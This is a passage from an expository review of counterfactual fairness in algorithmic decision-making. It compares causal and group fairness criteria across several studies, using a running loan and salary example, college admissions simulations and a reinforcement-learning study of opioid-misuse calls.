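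Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause. Suppose the lender approves the 60 best-paid men and the 60 worst-paid women. The proof treats each approval as a fixed fact about the applicant. Under the salary equation, however, a woman with a U of 15 earns 53,000, which is too much for her to get a loan. If she were a man, she would earn 65,000 and get one.

Silva's counterexample uses a more sensible rule, which scores people by how far their salary is above or below their group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If salaries are normally distributed, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so any cut-off gives demographic parity. If ρ is the correlation between the scores a person would have as a woman and as a man, someone with a score of z would have an average score of ρz in the other group, with a variance of 1 − ρ².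 The two scores always agree only if ρ is 1, and no records can establish that it is.

The salary equation assumes that ρ is 1, since each person has a single U with the same effect in both worlds. Under that assumption, any score that is linear in salary and sex and satisfies demographic parity depends only on U, so it is also counterfactually fair. Silva concludes that the two criteria coincide only under strong causal assumptions. He is right about the definition, but De Lara and colleagues warned that companies could abuse the freedom that Rosenblatt and Witter use.

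Rosenblatt and Witter also tested two shortcuts that need no causal model. One takes each person's rank within their own group and gives them the value at that rank in the whole population. In the salary example, the woman who earns 40,000 and the man who earns 52,000 both earn more than 55% of their own sex, so both would get a value of 46,000. The other shortcut standardises predictions within each group.

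On the law school data, the shortcuts had typical errors of 0.921 and 0.919. Of the two methods from Kusner and colleagues, the one that estimates students' knowledge had an error of 0.936, and the one that uses remainders had an error of 0.908. Rosenblatt and Witter say that the shortcuts beat the existing methods on fairness, accuracy and efficiency, but the remainders method was more accurate. Its predictions, however, differed clearly between the four groups defined by race and sex, which Silva blames on a poor causal model and not on the definition. A law school that relied on this method would still have treated the groups differently, but it could have found the problem by comparing predictions across the groups.

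Another reason Rosenblatt and Witter prefer the shortcuts is that these keep people within a group in the same order as the ordinary predictions. In a random sample of 40 Black men, the shortcuts preserved this order, while the causal methods changed it considerably. Keeping the order makes decisions easier to explain, but it also preserves any unfairness within the group, as the mappings into the fair world do.

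### How the groups came to differ

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, argue that demographic parity is only one of several group measures that can match counterfactual fairness. The right one depends on why the groups differ in the records. They give three examples:

- Race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether someone commits it. With this kind of measurement error, counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity.
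- Medical records include only people who had a laboratory test, and both illness and socioeconomic status affect who has one. This is selection on the outcome, and the matching measure is equalized odds.
- A bank has records only of its own customers, whose finances and group affected their choice of bank. This is selection on the predictors. The matching measure is calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group.

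They tested this on US census data, adding an invented protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. The table gives the difference between the groups on each measure for a counterfactually fair predictor.

| Source of the bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
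| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each case, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared on the expected measure and remained on the others. With either kind of selection, the groups' rates of positive predictions stayed 13 or 14 percentage points apart. With selection on the outcome, counterfactual fairness coincides with a measure that predictions always satisfy if they exactly copy past outcomes.

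These equivalences rest on the assumption that changing the protected attribute would not change the outcome. This assumption fails for the lender if sex affects salary and salary affects repayment. Anthis and Veitch also assume that causal effects do not happen to cancel out. But a developer who trains a model for demographic parity may create such a cancellation on purpose, so passing a parity test is weak evidence that such a model is counterfactually fair.

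### Equal chances at the same level of ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) replaces overall parity with a stricter condition. It studies predictions of students' grades, using a model in which gender, ability (V) and luck affect coursework. Ability is independent of gender, and the modeller can work out a student's ability from their coursework and gender. The counterfactual keeps the student's ability but draws new luck, such as whether a neighbour interrupts their homework.

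They prove that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity among students of the same ability:

P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a′)

This has to hold for every grade y and every level of ability v. In the salary example, U takes the place of V. Approving the best-paid men and the worst-paid women satisfies overall parity but fails this condition, because men with a U of 15 get loans and women with a U of 15 do not.

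The result supports Silva's claim that overall parity is not enough, but still connects the two criteria. It also gives a way to correct an existing predictor. The modeller ranks a student's prediction among those for students of the same gender and ability, finds the prediction at that rank for each gender, and takes a weighted average. Halving the guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness takes roughly eight times as many records. The guarantee assumes the measure of ability is correct, so an error in that measure could leave unfairness that more data would not remove.

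### Policies that everyone would reject

Giving everyone an equal chance can be a poor way to distribute loans or university places. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues sort causal definitions of fairness into two families. One limits the effect of decisions on disparities, for example by requiring a college to admit, from each racial group, the same share of the applicants who would graduate if admitted. The other limits the effect of protected attributes on decisions, and includes counterfactual fairness and its path-specific versions.

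They evaluate these definitions by the preferences of people who disagree about diversity. In their college example, the value of admitting an applicant with characteristics x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × m

where m is 1 for members of an underrepresented group and 0 for others, and λ is zero or positive and measures how much someone values diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy, with no more places, is better for everyone whatever their λ.

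Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that counterfactually fair policies are strongly dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. Exceptions exist, but a randomly chosen distribution has zero probability of being one. The same holds for path-specific fairness and for two of the three definitions they study in the other family. The third, which compares rejected applicants, allows undominated policies in general but not in the college example.

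Part of the proof is intuitive. An undominated policy admits the most promising applicants in each group, down to a cut-off for that group. Under the definition that compares applicants who would graduate, at most one set of cut-offs can satisfy the fairness condition and fill the available places. Even this set usually fails, because a slight change in the applicants is enough to violate the condition.

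In a simulation with 100,000 college applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which affected both preparation for college and test scores. The college saw only race and the test score. For every fairness definition tested, some other policy would have produced more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group. Under counterfactual fairness, the college's best option was a lottery in which all applicants had the same chance of admission.

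The lottery follows from four steps:

1. Take an applicant with the highest chance of admission.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance she would have in the other group, over all the test scores she might have there.
3. If every score is possible, the average can equal the highest chance only if everyone in the other group has that chance.
4. By the same requirement, every member of her own group must match the average of the other group, so they all have it too.

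If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could choose by age but still not by test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe this as a largely unintended consequence of the mathematics.

The salary equation avoids the lottery because a woman's salary determines exactly what she would earn as a man. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception but expect it to be rare, since the effects of race probably vary between people. The difference matters a great deal to the lender. Suppose it has money for 90 loans and compares three rules:

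| Rule | Women approved | Men approved | Borrowers' average salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of at least 46 | 30 | 60 | 56,000 |
| U of at least 2, fair if U has the same effect on both sexes | 45 | 45 | 55,000 |
| Lottery, fair if the salaries a person would have as a woman and as a man are unrelated | 45 | 45 | 44,000 |

Moving from the old rule to the rule based on U gives women 15 more loans and lowers borrowers' average salary by 1,000. People can reasonably disagree about that exchange. The lottery gives women no more loans than the rule based on U, and its borrowers earn 11,000 less on average. The lender could approve the top 46 women and the top 44 men instead, which would give women more loans than the lottery does and result in a higher average salary among borrowers. Yet the records fit both causal models equally well.

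### Whose preferences count

Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that everyone ranks the applicants within each group in the same order and cares only about results. This leaves out anyone who objects to judging a woman by a salary that discrimination has lowered, even if ignoring that salary leads to more defaults. The theorem shows that counterfactual fairness leads to fewer graduates or less diversity, but such a person may think fairness is worth that loss.

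Silva replies to such complaints that anyone who expects counterfactual fairness to solve allocation problems has misunderstood it. A college could predict first-year grades fairly and then use a separate rule to distribute places, perhaps with a minimum number for students from a particular background. This describes the criterion's purpose well, but it doesn't help much in the simulated college, where a fair prediction cannot use the test score and so gives the college no reason to prefer one applicant to another.

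The goals themselves may also be unfair. In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) imagine an employer that wants as many satisfied customers as possible. It measures each employee's contribution by multiplying the quality of their work by the hours they work. People who take parental leave work fewer hours, so the employer gains by guessing from age and gender who will take it.

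If parental leave is the protected attribute, counterfactual fairness allows a hiring rule designed to identify future parents from their job applications. Future leave has no effect on an application, so every rule based only on applications is counterfactually fair.

Jørgensen and colleagues would change the employer's goal. The employer could measure each person's hours against the average for people with the same leave status. Once it knew the quality of someone's work, knowing whether they will take leave would no longer help. More generally, they call a goal fair if someone who already knew the "essential features" would not make better decisions by also knowing the protected attribute. They accept that choosing those features takes ethical judgement as well as knowledge of the field.

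Nilforoshan and colleagues also recommend building values such as diversity into the goal instead of restricting the policy, though they admit that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to learn what people want. But if every decision-maker wants to avoid employing parents, a policy they all prefer can still be unfair.

### What happens after the decision

Counterfactually fair decisions can still have unequal results. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a borrower who can repay a loan but could not have done so as a member of another group. A counterfactually fair lender makes the same decision for both versions of this person. If both get the loan, the version who can't repay it defaults and ends up with a worse credit score.

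Lookahead counterfactual fairness therefore applies to people's later circumstances. Let F be the outcome after a person has responded to the prediction. The requirement is

P(F(a, U) = f | X = x, A = a) = P(F(a′, U) = f | X = x, A = a)

Zuo and colleagues assume that people respond by improving their background factors, and that they improve more when the score rewards improvement more. Suppose the lender scores applicants by U, and everyone responds by raising their U by 3. The woman's income rises from 40,000 to 43,000, and her male counterpart's rises from 52,000 to 55,000. Their scores are equal both before and after, but the gap between their incomes is still 12,000.

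Zuo and colleagues state as a general theorem that a counterfactually fair predictor leaves such a gap whenever outcomes already differ between the two worlds and the response depends only on U and the prediction. The claim holds for equations like the one for salary, but not for all equations. For example, if the pay penalty disappeared above a certain U, the same improvement could raise both people above that level and close the gap.

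Their solution is to let the score depend on C, the outcome the person would have in the other group:

score = p₁C² + p₂C + p₃ + h(U)

The function h and the numbers p₂ and p₃ can take whatever values make the predictions most accurate. If η measures how strongly people respond, the salary equation gives a response of η(2p₁C + p₂ + h′(U)), where h′ is the slope of h. Setting p₁ to 1/(2η) makes the response equal to C plus an amount that is the same for the woman and her counterpart. Suppose that amount is −40. Her C is 52, so she raises her salary by 12,000. His C is 40, so his salary doesn't change, and both end up earning 52,000.

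The woman and her counterpart get different scores at the start, so this predictor is not counterfactually fair. The pay penalty also remains in the equation, and the method closes the gap by getting the disadvantaged person to improve more. She earns as much as he does because she has raised her U from 2 to 14, while his is still 2.

Zuo and colleagues compared predictors on simulated data and on the law school data, where they used sex as the protected attribute. The later gap in the table is the average difference between people's outcomes in the two worlds after they have responded.

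| Predictor | Error, simulation | Later gap, simulation | Error, law school | Later gap, law school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.036 | 1.296 | 0.393 | 0.026 |
| Counterfactually fair | 0.520 | 1.296 | 0.496 | 0.026 |
| Lookahead, p₁ at half strength | Not reported | Not reported | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| Lookahead, p₁ at full strength | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 0.000 |

The standard counterfactually fair predictor did not reduce the later gap, and the lookahead version removed it. But Zuo and colleagues calculated everyone's response with the same formula they had used to design the predictor, so the experiments confirm the algebra and do not show how real students or borrowers would behave. The gap in the law school data was also only 0.026 to begin with, on a grade scale from −4 to 4. They prove that the lookahead version removes the gap for linear models, but for some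 other models they prove only that the gap shrinks.

A lender might want both equal decisions and equal later outcomes. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) finds that at most one policy can achieve the counterfactual versions of both, and often none can. In the salary example, suppose a woman and her counterpart each have a probability p of getting a loan. If he will earn 12,000 more than her whether or not they get loans, no value of p closes the gap. If she would instead earn 4,000 more than him with a loan and 12,000 less without one, the average gap is zero only when 4p = 12(1 − p), so p has to be 75%.

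Silva suggests changing who bears the risk. Governments or charities could cover some of the losses when disadvantaged borrowers default, and governments could give banks tax incentives to lend to them. A university could make it easy for struggling students to move to a programme that suits them better. The lending measures would make a fair loan less risky for someone who still has to repay it from an unfairly low salary, but they would not remove the pay gap.

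### Repeated decisions

Many institutions make repeated decisions about the same person. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) points out that a protected attribute then affects a person's present circumstances both directly and through earlier circumstances and decisions. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which series of decisions brings the best results over time, therefore needs a different definition of fairness than a single loan decision does.

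Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem using data from PowerED, a 12-week programme to reduce the misuse of opioid painkillers. Each week, software used information such as patients' reported pain to choose between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. An earlier study found that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. Software that treats such reports as accurate could underestimate Hispanic patients' pain and give them fewer calls from counsellors.

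Their method estimates what each person's circumstances would be in every group and gives the program all the estimates. In the salary example, the woman who earns 40,000 and the man who earns 52,000 both become the pair (40, 52), so the program cannot treat them differently. The estimates assume that people keep their rank when their group changes, given their earlier circumstances and the decisions made about them. Under this assumption and some others, Zhang and colleagues prove limits on how unfair each step can be and how much overall benefit can be lost.

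The definition compares people with counterparts who received the same past decisions. Suppose the lender refused the woman a loan last year that she would have got as a man, and that the loan would have raised her salary by 3,000. This year, the definition still compares her with a man whom the lender refused last year and who earns 52,000, not with one who got the loan and earns 55,000. A new fair policy can therefore leave the effects of earlier unfair decisions in place. The definition also applies only to the decisions, so the women's salaries may stay below the men's however many fair decisions follow.

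An auditor can read a counterfactual world's equations to see whether it keeps the pay penalty. But neither the equations nor the approval rates can show whether the additional loans made under fair lending help women earn more and narrow the actual pay gap, or leave some of them in debt. To find out, the lender would have to follow its borrowers' salaries and repayments for years.
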